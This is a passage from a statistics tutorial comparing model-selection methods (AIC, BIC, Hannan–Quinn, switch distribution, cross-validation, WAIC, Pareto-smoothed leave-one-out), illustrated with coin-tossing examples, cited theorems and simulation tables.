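The analyst who always fits the coin's bias never loses more than 0.7 bits on average. That is a reasonable policy when there is one doubtful parameter and the analyst doesn't care whether the coin is fair. With many doubtful parameters the losses add up, because fitting each one loses 0.7 bits whether or not it is useful.

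### Consistent and efficient selection

Statisticians usually compare the criteria by their behaviour as n grows. Besides consistency (a probability approaching 1 of choosing the smallest true model), they look at efficiency. Selection is efficient if the ratio

(excess error of the selected model) / (lowest excess error among the candidates)

approaches 1 in probability. Excess error here means out-of-sample error minus the part that no predictor could avoid. Subtracting that part makes efficiency hard to achieve. Ding and colleagues give the example of a series from an autoregression of order 2. The total errors of orders 2 and 3 become indistinguishable as n grows, but the excess error of order 3 remains 1.5 times as large.

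Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, worked out when each kind of penalty has these properties in linear regression. The deciding question is whether the candidates include true models whose size stays fixed as n grows:

| | Several true candidates of fixed size | No true candidate, and larger ones keep getting closer |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, Mallows's Cp, leave-one-out | Neither consistent nor efficient | Efficient |
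| BIC | Consistent and efficient | Generally not efficient |

Shao's results also need technical conditions, such as a limit on how many candidates are nearly as good as the best. If exactly one candidate of fixed size is true, AIC is consistent too, because there is no larger true model to choose by mistake. BIC's consistency requires only that the penalty per parameter grows without limit but more slowly than n.

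The usual forms of MDL belong with BIC, because their penalty also grows by about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) puts Bayes factors and prequential codes in the same group. All are typically consistent, but in many settings their excess error shrinks more slowly than the best possible rate, by a factor of up to about log n.

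BIC's slower rate comes from its heavier penalty on each parameter. Suppose no candidate is true, and the error of the best member of a k-parameter model falls in proportion to 1/k². On average, AIC correctly balances this error against the error added by estimating k parameters. BIC treats each estimated parameter as adding ln n − 1 times as much error as it does. With 10,000 observations, it therefore chooses about half as many parameters as would be best, and its excess error is 69% above the minimum possible. With a million observations, its excess error is 2.1 times the minimum. BIC's predictions still improve with more data, but the ratio of its excess error to the minimum keeps growing.

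One of Shao's examples, which goes back to Stone, shows that BIC can select the wrong model even when a true model is among the candidates, if the true model's size grows with the data. Suppose a clinic measures 1,000 patients twice each, and an analyst must choose between one common mean and a separate mean for every patient, which is the true model. Let σ² be the known variance of the measurement error and τ² the variance of the patients' real means. For new measurements of the same patients, the common mean has an excess squared error of τ², and the separate means have an excess of σ²/2. Separate means therefore predict better once τ² exceeds 0.5σ², which is also where AIC starts to select them. BIC's penalty is ln 2,000 = 7.6 per mean, so it selects them only when τ² exceeds 3.3σ². If the clinic adds more patients, still with two measurements each, BIC's threshold rises further.

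The same example shows a limit to AIC's tendency to overfit. If the patients are all alike, adding 999 useless means lowers minus twice the log-likelihood by about 999, with a standard deviation of 45. AIC's penalty for them is 1,998, so AIC almost never selects the model that adds all of them together. It tends to select a few useless parameters when each can be added separately.

### Why no method has both strengths

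As the table for the coin shows, AIC is safer in the worst case and BIC is more reliable when the coin is fair. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no method can match both. The proof uses a stricter standard than efficiency, called minimax-rate optimality. A method meets it if its highest average excess error, over all the parameter values that could be true, shrinks as fast as any method's can, apart from a constant factor. For a fixed number of parameters the fastest rate is 1/n, so the method's highest total excess loss over n new observations must stay bounded as n grows. Yang showed that this loss grows without limit under any consistent method for choosing between nested linear regressions with normal errors.

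The coin example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a method calls the coin biased when the proportion of heads is more than t standard errors from one half.

1. If the coin is fair, a consistent method must eventually stop calling it biased. The probability of exceeding the threshold has to approach zero, so t must grow without limit.
2. Now take a coin whose real chance of heads is t/2 standard errors above one half. The proportion passes the threshold only if luck adds another t/2 standard errors, which becomes ever rarer as t grows. The method almost always calls this coin fair.
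3. That mistake costs about t²/8 nats over n new tosses, which also grows without limit.

A cleverer rule cannot avoid this, because for a bias in a known direction, a simple threshold detects the biased coin at least as often as any other rule with the same rate of false alarms. AIC avoids it by keeping its threshold t at 1.41, but that fixed threshold also makes AIC inconsistent.

How much a criterion gives up for consistency depends on how fast t grows. In 1979 Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn proposed a criterion with a penalty of 2c ln ln n per parameter, where c is slightly more than 1. They based it on the law of the iterated logarithm. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will keep straying to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors from one half, but it will exceed any fixed larger multiple of that distance only finitely often. A slightly larger threshold therefore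 guarantees that the false alarms eventually stop. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) uses the same comparison for factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. Unnecessary factors improve the log-likelihood by at most the order of ln ln n. BIC's penalty outgrows this improvement, whereas AIC's stays constant.

The figures below are for one extra parameter in large samples, with c = 1 for Hannan–Quinn. They include the highest average excess loss, in bits over n new observations.

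| n | | AIC | Hannan–Quinn | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keeps a useless parameter | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| | Highest cost | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | Keeps a useless parameter | 16% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| | Highest cost | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | Keeps a useless parameter | 16% | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| | Highest cost | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

These totals are small. BIC's 5.6 bits are spread over a million observations and apply only if the real chance of heads is about 0.5017. But the losses add up when there are many doubtful parameters near the threshold.

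The theorem also applies outside regression. van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, report that it holds for tests such as whether a coin is fair or has an unknown bias. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a version for choosing between one population and a mixture of two. Averaging the candidates' predictions does not avoid the conflict. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) notes that Bayesian model averaging with subjective priors also misses the minimax rate.

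One objection to the minimax standard is that its worst case changes with n. In step 2, the coin gets closer to fair as the tosses accumulate, whereas a real coin stays the same, and for any one coin BIC eventually makes the right choice and keeps making it. But an analyst has one sample of a given size and cannot tell whether the real effect lies near the threshold for that size. The minimax standard suits an analyst who wants protection against that possibility, though there is little reason to use it if one expects effects to be either absent or large.

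### The catch-up phenomenon and the switch distribution

van Erven and colleagues trace the slow rate of Bayesian methods and BIC to the poor early predictions of larger models, which still count against them after they have become the better predictors. They call this the catch-up phenomenon.

Their example uses two models of the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one that predicts each character from the previous one and another that uses the previous two. The book has 84 different symbols, so the models have 6,972 and 585,648 parameters. Over the first 26,000 characters, the smaller model built a lead of about 7,200 bits. The larger model predicted better from then on, but it only caught up overall at about character 58,000. Between those points, Bayesian model averaging continued to follow the smaller model and lost about 7,200 bits as a result.

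The effect also occurs with a single parameter. If a coin's real chance of heads is 0.51, a model that estimates the chance from the tosses predicts better on average than one that assumes a fair coin once there are more than 2,500 tosses, the point at which the bias equals one standard error. BIC typically starts to select the fitted model only after more than 20,000. At 20,000 tosses, assuming the coin is fair adds 5.8 bits of loss over the next 20,000, compared with 0.7 for the fitted model.

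The proposed remedy, the switch distribution, is a universal code that allows for a change of model partway through the data. With two models, it averages over strategies that predict with the smaller model up to some observation and with the larger one afterwards. The larger model can become the better predictor as its parameters are estimated from more data, even if the source stays the same. In the version van der Pas and Grünwald analyse, switches can occur only at observations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a switch at 2ⁱ has a prior weight of 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). The analyst selects the larger model if the switch distribution gives the data a higher probability than the smaller model does.

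For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayes factor with a uniform prior was 1.10 in favour of the fair coin. If the heads arrive at a steady rate, the switch distribution gives a ratio of 1.10 in favour of the unknown bias. This is because it includes strategies that predict with the fair coin for the first 7, 15 or 31 tosses, which avoid most of the predictive accuracy lost by estimating the bias from few tosses. The evidence is still very weak, but it now favours the same model as AIC.

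For more than two models, van Erven and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of models times the number of observations. The algorithm keeps two weights for each model, one for strategies that may switch again and one for strategies that have made their last switch.

1. After each observation, the algorithm multiplies both of a model's weights by the probability the model gave to that observation.
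2. It takes a small share of every "may switch again" weight, which falls roughly as 1/n, and pools these shares.
3. It distributes the pool among all the models, divided between the two kinds of weight.
4. At any point, the analyst selects the model with the largest total weight.

The weights for strategies that have stopped switching are there to make the method consistent. Without them, it would never settle on one model.

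van der Pas and Grünwald proved that for two nested models of a common type, which includes the coin, the highest average excess error is at most of the order of (log log n)/n. That is close to the ideal 1/n, and better than the (log n)/n of Bayes factors. The extra factor reflects the number of possible switch points. There are only about log₂ n powers of two up to n, so specifying one takes a number of bits proportional to log log n. At realistic sample sizes this is not negligible. Specifying a switch near observation one million costs about 9 bits, while BIC's penalty for one parameter is 10 bits. The gain is much larger when the bigger model has many more parameters, as with the two models of *Alice*, since the cost of specifying the switch stays the same.

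In their 2011 paper, van Erven and colleagues present switching as a solution to the conflict between AIC and BIC. This does not contradict Yang's theorem, because they add up the prediction losses from the first observation to the nth, while the theorem concerns the error at n alone. By the cumulative measure, one method can be both consistent and optimal in many settings. They report that in simulations the switch distribution predicted about as well as leave-one-out cross-validation and never did substantially worse than it or AIC.

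Some Bayesians objected that the catch-up phenomenon only reveals a bad prior or a bad model, which the analyst should replace. On the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, switching beat Bayesian averaging by about 40,000 bits. The Bayesian average itself gave a gap that large a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, so something in the models or priors was wrong. The inventors of switching accept this, but reply that analysts often have to work with imperfect models and cannot search forever for better ones. Their reply is convincing for prediction, where the user needs only the best available forecast.

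Hannan–Quinn achieves the same rate and is much simpler to calculate. The main practical advantage of switching is for analysts who look at the data while deciding when to stop collecting it. If the coin is fair, the probability that the switch distribution's ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever stopping rule the analyst uses. AIC gives no such guarantee, and Hannan–Quinn gives one only in the limit. Van der Pas and Grünwald cite a survey in which about 55% of psychologists admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking their results for significance.

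### The bridge criterion

Yang's theorem allows a method to be consistent when a small true model exists and efficient when none does, because efficiency concerns one fixed source at a time. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) proposed such a criterion for autoregressions. Its penalty for the kth term is 2M/k, where M is the largest order under consideration and grows with n. With M = 15, the penalty is 30 for the first term, 7.5 for the fourth and 2 for the fifteenth. The penalty for adding a term is therefore heavy when the autoregression is short, as under BIC, and close to AIC's when it is long.

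The criterion is consistent if the true order is finite, and it predicts about as well as AIC if the true order is infinite or high relative to the sample size. The analyst does not have to know which case applies. However, the criterion is not minimax-rate optimal, and it needs candidates with a natural ordering, such as successive lags.

Other methods use the data to decide between AIC and BIC. In 2007, Ing and Yang separately suggested comparing the model BIC chooses from part of the data with the one it chooses from the full data. If the two differ, the best model is probably still growing with n, and AIC is the better choice. If they agree, the analyst keeps BIC's model. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) develops an index for the same purpose and shows that the combined method is efficient in both parametric and nonparametric cases if the index distinguishes them well enough.

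### Which criterion to use

The purpose of the analysis should usually decide.

| Purpose | Belief about the candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | All are approximations, with many small effects | AIC, or AICc if k is more than a few per cent of n |
| Prediction | A few large effects and nothing else | BIC, although AIC will cost little more |
| Deciding which effects exist | A small true model is plausible and n is large | BIC, or a Bayes factor with a considered prior |
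| Deciding which effects exist | Many small effects are likely | Neither; report estimates with their uncertainty |
| Testing while data arrive | One model is a single distribution, such as the fair coin | Bayes factor or switch distribution |

Believing that every model is wrong is not by itself a reason to prefer AIC. Ding and colleagues point out that one small model can remain the best predictor over a wide range of sample sizes, such as 100 to 2,000, even when the truth is infinitely complicated. Within that range, BIC's tendency to make a stable choice does no harm. The choice between AIC and BIC therefore depends on whether the best candidate would change if the sample were, say, twice as large.

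Sample size also affects how to interpret BIC's choice of a smaller model. With 100 observations, BIC often misses an effect of two standard errors, so its choice is poor evidence that the effect is absent. With a million observations, the effects it misses are tiny. Such effects may still improve prediction slightly, which is a reason to prefer AIC when n is large and using an extra parameter has no drawback. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of wrong regression models that fit almost equally well at every sample size. BIC eventually always selects the smaller model of each pair, even though the larger one predicts better.

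### When AIC and BIC disagree

If the two criteria select different models, the data support the extra parameters moderately but not strongly. An analyst should report both choices and then compare the models on the predictions that matter. For example, if a decision would be the same whether the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6, the analyst need not choose a model. Picking whichever criterion gives the preferred answer is a hidden form of selection, so the analyst should name the main criterion before seeing the scores.

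Averaging the models often gives better predictions than choosing one. The Akaike weights are 0.73 for the fitted coin and 0.27 for the fair one, which give an averaged chance of heads of 0.573. Weights calculated from BIC in the same way are 0.43 and 0.57, which give 0.543. Both averages avoid the jump from 0.5 to 0.6 that one more head can cause if we choose a single model.

The benefit depends on the size of the real effect. For one doubtful parameter in a large sample, the average excess loss in bits over n new observations is:

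| Real effect, in standard errors | Select by AIC | Average with Akaike weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.07 |

Averaging helps most when the effect is weak or absent, and predicts slightly worse than selection when the effect is strong enough for selection to find it reliably. With two models and equal prior weights, a Bayesian average's total loss in predicting the observations one after another is at most 1 bit more than the better model's, whatever the data. But the catch-up phenomenon shows that the model that is better overall may have predicted worse than the other for long stretches.

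Averaging models does not settle whether the coin is fair, and the result is harder to explain than a single model. Faults in the weights also affect the average. If ten candidates are nearly identical, Akaike weights count them as ten separate models, which pulls the average towards them, so the analyst should remove near-duplicates first.

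## When to use a criterion and when to hold data out

In large samples, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation usually choose the same model if the loss is log loss. Stone (1977) showed why in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*. If a model is true and fitted by maximum likelihood, its total leave-one-out loss approaches half its AIC, which is the total training loss plus one nat per parameter. For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, twice the leave-one-out loss of the fitted model is 136.63, and its AIC is 136.60. The two methods make the same choice between the fair coin and the fitted one for every possible number of heads except 1 and 99, where leaving out the only head or the only tail gives that toss a predicted probability of zero and an infinite loss.

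### Why leave-one-out resembles AIC

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the log loss of observation i, and θ̂₋ᵢ for the estimate without that observation. At the full estimate θ̂ the slopes of all n losses add up to zero, so without observation i the remaining slopes add up to −ℓᵢ′(θ̂). The estimate then moves until the remaining slopes cancel again. The total loss has a curvature of about nV, where V is the average curvature for one observation, so the distance is

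θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ ℓᵢ′(θ̂)/(nV)

This move raises the loss on observation i by its slope times the distance, or ℓᵢ′(θ̂)²/(nV). Summing over all the observations gives

leave-one-out loss ≈ training loss + J/V

where J is the average squared slope. For the fitted coin, the slope is −1.67 for a head and 2.5 for a tail. The squares average 4.17, which is also the value of V, so the correction is one nat. With k parameters the correction is tr(JV⁻¹), the same trace as in Takeuchi's criterion, and it equals k when the model is true. Leave-one-out therefore adjusts automatically for some kinds of wrong model, whereas AIC does not.

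Leave-one-out cross-validation shares AIC's tendency to keep useless parameters. Stone showed that adding d useless parameters improves the leave-one-out score by X/2 − d nats, where X is a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. The score therefore improves about 16% of the time when one useless parameter is added, and about 3% of the time when ten are added together.

### How much to leave out

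Leaving out more data at a time makes cross-validation stricter. Shao proved that in linear regression, cross-validation that fits on m of the n observations and averages over many splits behaves like a criterion with a penalty per parameter of

n/m + 1

The two terms correspond to the two halves of AIC's penalty. The 1 corrects for the full training loss being too low. The n/m is the loss from predicting new data with estimated parameters, which is larger when the estimates come from fewer observations. When m is close to n, the penalty is about 2, as in AIC. If the held-out share approaches 100% as n grows, the penalty increases without limit and cross-validation becomes consistent, like BIC, provided m still grows faster than the number of parameters.

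| Share held out each time | Penalty per parameter | Chance of keeping a useless parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | 2.0 | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 15% |
| 20% | 2.25 | 13% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 0.1% |

Five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation penalize extra parameters about as much as AIC does. To match BIC's penalty, an analyst would have to hold out 72 of 100 observations, or about 8,800 of 10,000.

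These figures depend on averaging over many splits. According to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes, a single random split into halves selects the larger model about 35% of the time when its extra parameter is useless, however large n is. Averaging over many such splits reduces this to 8%.

The formula is only approximate in small samples. Shao simulated 1,000 regressions with 40 observations and five candidate coefficients, two of them non-zero. Leave-one-out found the right model in 48% of them, AIC in 57%, a criterion close to BIC in 80%, and leaving out 25 observations at a time in 93%. According to the formula, the last two methods should have nearly the same penalty, about 3.7. Leaving out 25 was probably stricter because estimating several coefficients from 15 observations adds more error than the large-sample formula allows. When all five coefficients were non-zero, leaving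 out 25 chose too small a model in 5% of the simulations, while AIC never did.

### What a test set costs

Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6 and the fitted model estimates it exactly. On 20 test tosses, this model beats the fair-coin model only if at least 12 land heads, so the fair-coin model wins about 40% of the time. With 100 test tosses it still wins 18% of the time, and reducing this to 5% takes about 270 tosses.

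An analyst with 100 tosses in total also has to take the test tosses away from fitting. The next table compares AIC on all 100 tosses with one split into 80 for fitting and 20 for testing:

| Real chance of heads | Mistake | AIC | One 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Selects the unknown bias | 13% | 36% |
| 0.6 | Selects the fair coin | 30% | 37% |

The single split makes more mistakes in both cases. Cross-validation avoids most of this disadvantage by using every toss for testing.

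Fitting on less data also raises the estimated error, especially for large models. A correctly specified regression with six coefficients, fit on 20 observations, has an expected squared error of 1.46σ² at new predictor values. Five-fold cross-validation fits it on 16 observations, which raises the expected error by 14%, to 1.67σ². With two coefficients, the increase is 3%. If the analyst fits the six-coefficient model on 10 observations and tests it on the other 10, its expected error rises to 3σ².

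Leaving out even one observation can matter when each parameter is estimated from very few. For the clinic that measures 1,000 patients twice each, AIC starts to select separate means at the point where they begin to predict better than a common mean. Shao's formula shows that leave-one-out cross-validation selects separate means only when the variance of the patients' true means is twice as large as at that point, because it estimates the mean for each left-out measurement from the patient's one other measurement.

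### When each approach is preferable

A criterion is a good choice when the sample is small, the likelihood is standard and there are only a few candidates. The analyst can fit each model to all the data and avoid the risk of an unlucky split. A criterion is also useful when one fit takes hours, or when the data are connected and can't be divided cleanly, as in a single social network. Carnegie Mellon University's notes recommend cross-validation for prediction when the sample and the computing budget are reasonable, and AIC when either is too small.

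Computing time matters less for linear regression, where leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one fit. An observation's leverage measures how strongly its outcome affects its own fitted value. Dividing the observation's residual by one minus its leverage gives the exact error from predicting it with a model fitted to the other observations. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that replacing every leverage with the average gives generalised cross-validation, which is close to AIC when there are few coefficients relative to the number of observations.

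Held-out data are preferable when the method has no likelihood, or when the user cares about a loss other than log loss. A bank may lose ten times as much from a bad loan as from refusing a good customer, and it can score held-out applicants by those losses, whereas AIC would rank the models by log loss. Held-out data are also safer when the analyst doubts the model's assumptions, or when fitting involves an automatic search, early stopping or manual adjustments, because a parameter count does not capture their effect on optimism. They are usually necessary to estimate the actual error, because a difference in AIC does not measure, for example, how often a medical test will be wrong.

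### Time series and grouped data

Held-out observations should be as unrelated to the training data as the cases the model will be used to predict. Arlot and Celisse note that data splitting assumes independent observations from one distribution. When observations are related, a random split leaks information from the test set into the training set.

Suppose a time series has a variance of 1, and the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.8 and fades geometrically with distance. After a random split, many held-out values have both neighbours in the training data, so a flexible model can interpolate between them with a squared error of 0.22. But even the best possible forecast has a squared error of 0.36 for the next value and 0.99 for a value ten steps ahead.

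The usual way to hold out data from a time series is to fit the model on the past, score it on later values as far ahead as it will have to forecast, then move the dividing point forward and repeat. For one-step forecasts, this works like a prequential code but allows any loss. Ding and colleagues report that adding up the squared errors from almost the beginning of the series selects models much as BIC does. If scoring starts so late that nearly all of the data come before it, the method can behave like AIC. An autoregression fitted by maximum likelihood also has an ordinary AIC, which needs no split because the likelihood already accounts for the dependence between values.

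With grouped data, the right split depends on where the model will be used. In the earlier example of 1,000 pupils at 20 schools, test scores have a correlation of 0.2 within schools. If the scores have a variance of 1, a model with a separate average for each school can predict a held-out pupil from 49 schoolmates with a squared error of 0.82. For a pupil at a new school, the model can use only the overall average, and the error is 1.01. Leaving out individual pupils is therefore correct for predictions about the same 20 schools, but predictions about other schools require leaving out whole schools.

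AIC has the same limitation, since it approximates leaving out one observation at a time. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) used simulated data to compare several criteria with the error from leaving out whole clusters. AIC and BIC became less accurate as the clustering grew stronger. A criterion adjusted for clusters remained accurate, though all the criteria did worse with only two observations per cluster.

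Duplicates are an extreme kind of grouping. When the clerk enters 50 tosses twice, the fitted coin still gets a better leave-one-out score than the fair coin, 136.6 against 138.6, because a copy of every held-out toss remains in the training data. Leaving out both copies together raises the fitted coin's score to 138.7, which puts the fair coin slightly ahead. Real data sets contain less obvious duplicates, such as two scans of the same patient.

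Preparing the data can also leak information, so filling in missing values and rescaling measurements belong inside each fold, as variable selection does.

### Why the winning score is too low

The bias from choosing the lowest of several scores can be large. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true error rate of 20%, and an analyst tests them on the same 400 cases. Each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the lowest will average about 15%. Scores from the same test cases are usually correlated, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.9, the lowest score would average about 18.4%.

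Criteria are subject to the same bias. If a coin is fair, AIC is an approximately unbiased estimate of the loss for both the fair model and the fitted one. But if an analyst picks the model with the lower AIC, that AIC underestimates the model's loss by about 0.6 bits on average in large samples. An analyst who uses AIC to decide separately on 20 useless parameters, whose estimates are independent, gets a score about 12 bits too low on average.

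A criterion can choose a good model even when its scores are biased. Leeb used 1,300 observations to search a space of 1,048,576 regression models, removing at each step the block of variables that mattered least to the fit. Generalised cross-validation tended to understate the error of the more complex models in this search, but the model it chose predicted about as well as the best candidate. The analyst could use that model but should not have reported the score as the model's error.

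A test set can reliably compare many candidates if they were all fixed before anyone looked at it. Carnegie Mellon University's notes derive a guarantee of this kind from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. With 10,000 test cases and a loss between 0 and 1, the scores of 100 candidates are all within 2.0 percentage points of their true values, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 candidates, the margin is only 2.5 points.

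The guarantee no longer holds when earlier test scores influence later candidates. Suppose the correct answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions are decided by tossing a fair coin. An analyst submits 500 sets of random guesses and sees only their scores. The best set will get about 55% right. But if the analyst reverses every set that scored below half and then takes a majority vote on each question, the result will score about 71%. Its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Researchers overfit the test set in the same way, though more slowly, when they repeatedly adjust a model and keep whatever improves its test score.

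Nested cross-validation deals with the bias by testing the whole selection procedure. In each outer fold, the analyst sets aside one part of the data, uses ordinary cross-validation on the rest to choose a model, refits that model and scores it on the part set aside. The outer scores estimate the error of the procedure, including the effect of choosing a model. The analyst then runs the same procedure on all the data to get the final model. With 20 candidates and five folds at both levels, the whole process takes 606 fits, compared with 101 for selection alone.

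When data are plentiful, holding out a test set until the end is simpler than using a criterion. For an error rate of about 20%, a test set of 400 cases gives a standard error of 2 percentage points, and 1,600 cases give 1 point.

### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation gives little information about whether one particular fit was lucky. Bates and colleagues prove this for least-squares regression with normal errors of constant variance. The cross-validation error depends only on the residuals, while the fitted model's real error depends on its coefficients, which are independent of the residuals for given predictor values. Cross-validating another set of outcomes at the same predictor values would therefore tell the analyst just as much about how far this model's error is from the average. A held-out test does measure the error of one fitted model, but if the analyst then refits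 on all the data, the score applies only to the earlier fit.

The standard error usually reported with cross-validation is the standard deviation of the n held-out losses divided by √n. This formula ignores the correlation between the losses. In the classification example with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, the real variance of the cross-validation error was 2.65 times the estimate, so confidence intervals based on the estimate should have been 1.6 times as wide. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of this variance.

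Bates and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by repeating cross-validation within many subsamples, and in many of their examples the resulting intervals have roughly the right coverage. They also call this nested cross-validation, but it calculates margins of error and does not correct for choosing the best of several models.

### WAIC and Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out

Bayesian analysts predict by averaging over the posterior, so they have no single set of fitted parameters to put into AIC. Two common replacements each require fitting the model only once.

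Sumio Watanabe developed the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) for models where counting parameters fails. It starts with the training log loss of the averaged predictions and adds, for each observation, the variance of its log loss across the posterior. For the coin with a uniform prior, the training loss is 67.30 nats and the variances add up to 0.99, for a total of 68.30. Exact Bayesian leave-one-out also gives 68.30 nats, or 98.5 bits. WAIC becomes unreliable when single observations have a strong influence, and the R package loo warns if any variance is above 0.4.

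Pareto-smoothed importance sampling approximates leave-one-out more directly:

1. The analyst draws a few thousand parameter values from the posterior given all the data.
2. To leave out observation i, the software weights each draw by 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which cancels that observation's influence on the posterior.
3. A few draws that make the observation very improbable can have enormous weights. The software fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed ones. With 4,000 draws, it smooths about 190.
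4. The weighted average of p(yᵢ | θ) over the draws is the predicted probability of the observation, and its negative logarithm is the leave-one-out loss.

The shape of the fitted Pareto distribution, k̂, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is and serves as a diagnostic. According to *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026), the estimate for an observation is reliable if k̂ is below

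min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

where S is the number of draws. The limit is 0.63 for 500 draws and 0.7 for more than about 2,200. A high k̂ means that the posterior would change a lot without the observation, so the analyst should check for an error in the data or a poor model. The usual remedy is to refit the model without each flagged observation. *Governing the Commons* (2024), a study of duplicated code in large software projects, found 12 data points above 0.7 in its chosen model and needed only 12 extra fits to check them.

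Applied researchers increasingly prefer Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out cross-validation to WAIC. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of young psychiatric inpatients with autism, gives the typical reasons. The two methods are equivalent in large samples, but Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out is more robust to influential observations and weak priors, and it shows when its approximation may have failed.

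Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested these methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets, with 100 runs of each. They found that the Pareto-smoothed total is reliable only if every k̂ is below 0.7. Moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to avoid refitting, was useful as a check but not as a replacement for the estimate. Sampling instead from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors was accurate in more of the experiments but required one more run of the sampler.

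Even refitting the model for every observation can give a wrong answer. If the observation left out is an extreme outlier, its average probability may depend on rare parameter values that a few thousand draws miss. Vehtari and Bockting therefore estimate the computational error of the total for each method, including refitting. They also account for errors tending to have the same sign when all the estimates use the same draws. Existing software treats the errors as independent, which understates the total error.

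Leaving out whole groups is harder, because removing many observations at once can change the posterior so much that reweighting fails. Integrating out each group's own parameters makes the calculation more accurate. A good k̂ means only that the software has computed the leave-one-out score accurately. The score still varies from sample to sample, so a small difference between two models can be due to chance.

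### Simulations with small samples

AIC and cross-validation give similar results for prediction in most comparisons. *Evaluating Prediction Performance* (2025) simulated regressions with 15 candidate variables, seven of them relevant, and samples of 100 or 400. It generated 2,000 data sets for each of 128 scenarios and tested each fitted model on 100,000 new cases. AIC and ten-fold cross-validation performed similarly, and both predicted better than BIC except when the samples were large, the noise was low and the variables were only weakly correlated.

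*To tune or not to tune* (2021) examined ridge logistic regression, in which the analyst chooses how strongly to shrink the coefficients. The next table shows the root mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, in percentage points, when 25% of cases have the outcome. The last column is for an analyst who could see the real probabilities when choosing the amount of shrinkage.

| Predictors | Observations | AIC | Ten-fold, log loss | Classification error | Best possible choice |
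|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 250 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 250 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The cross-validation in the fourth column was repeated over many random splits. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice between AIC and cross-validation, which made almost no difference. With two predictors and 500 observations, choosing by classification error more than doubled the error of the probabilities. Classification error depends only on whether a prediction falls on the right side of a threshold, so it barely distinguishes good probabilities from poor ones.

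Plain AIC does badly when there are many candidate predictors relative to the amount of data. In simulations with 100 predictors, *lassopack* (2019) used AIC to tune the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to zero. The resulting models included around 18 to 20 useless predictors on average, and their predictions were among the worst. Tuning with AICc or criteria similar to BIC gave better predictions.

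The ranking changes when the aim is to find the relevant variables. Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, simulated regressions with six candidate variables, three of them relevant, and between 50 and 6,400 observations. As the sample grew, the rate at which BIC selected exactly the three relevant variables approached 100%, while AIC's rate levelled off at about 69%. The lasso tuned by ten-fold cross-validation never exceeded 23%. The lasso shrinks the coefficients of relevant variables along with those of irrelevant ones, so the penalty that gives the best predictions is often too weak to remove all the irrelevant variables. For a small effect, even BIC needed 1,600 to 3,200 observations to get close to its maximum success rate.

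A smaller model may predict nearly as well as a larger one. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) compared rules for choosing the penalty strength in models of survival times. An AIC-type rule and minimizing the cross-validation error most often gave the best predictions, but they selected many irrelevant variables. A BIC-type rule gave much smaller models with only slightly worse predictions, as did choosing the strongest penalty whose cross-validation error was within one standard error of the minimum.

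Some samples are too small for any of these methods. *Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?* examined the choice among four models for combining the results of medical studies. In a large database of such analyses, the median one has only five estimates. With five estimates, AIC selected the right model in 76% of simulations if all the studies measured the same effect, but in only 8% if the real effects varied in the standard way. The figures for BIC were 70% and 9%. When all the studies measured the same effect, AIC did better than BIC with three or five estimates and worse with ten, as expected, since the two penalties are equal at about eight observations. An analyst with five estimates cannot usefully hold any out either, and would do better to choose the model on other grounds and report how much the conclusion depends on it.

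### A combined procedure

An analyst can use both approaches, with a criterion or cross-validation to choose the model and untouched data to measure its error.

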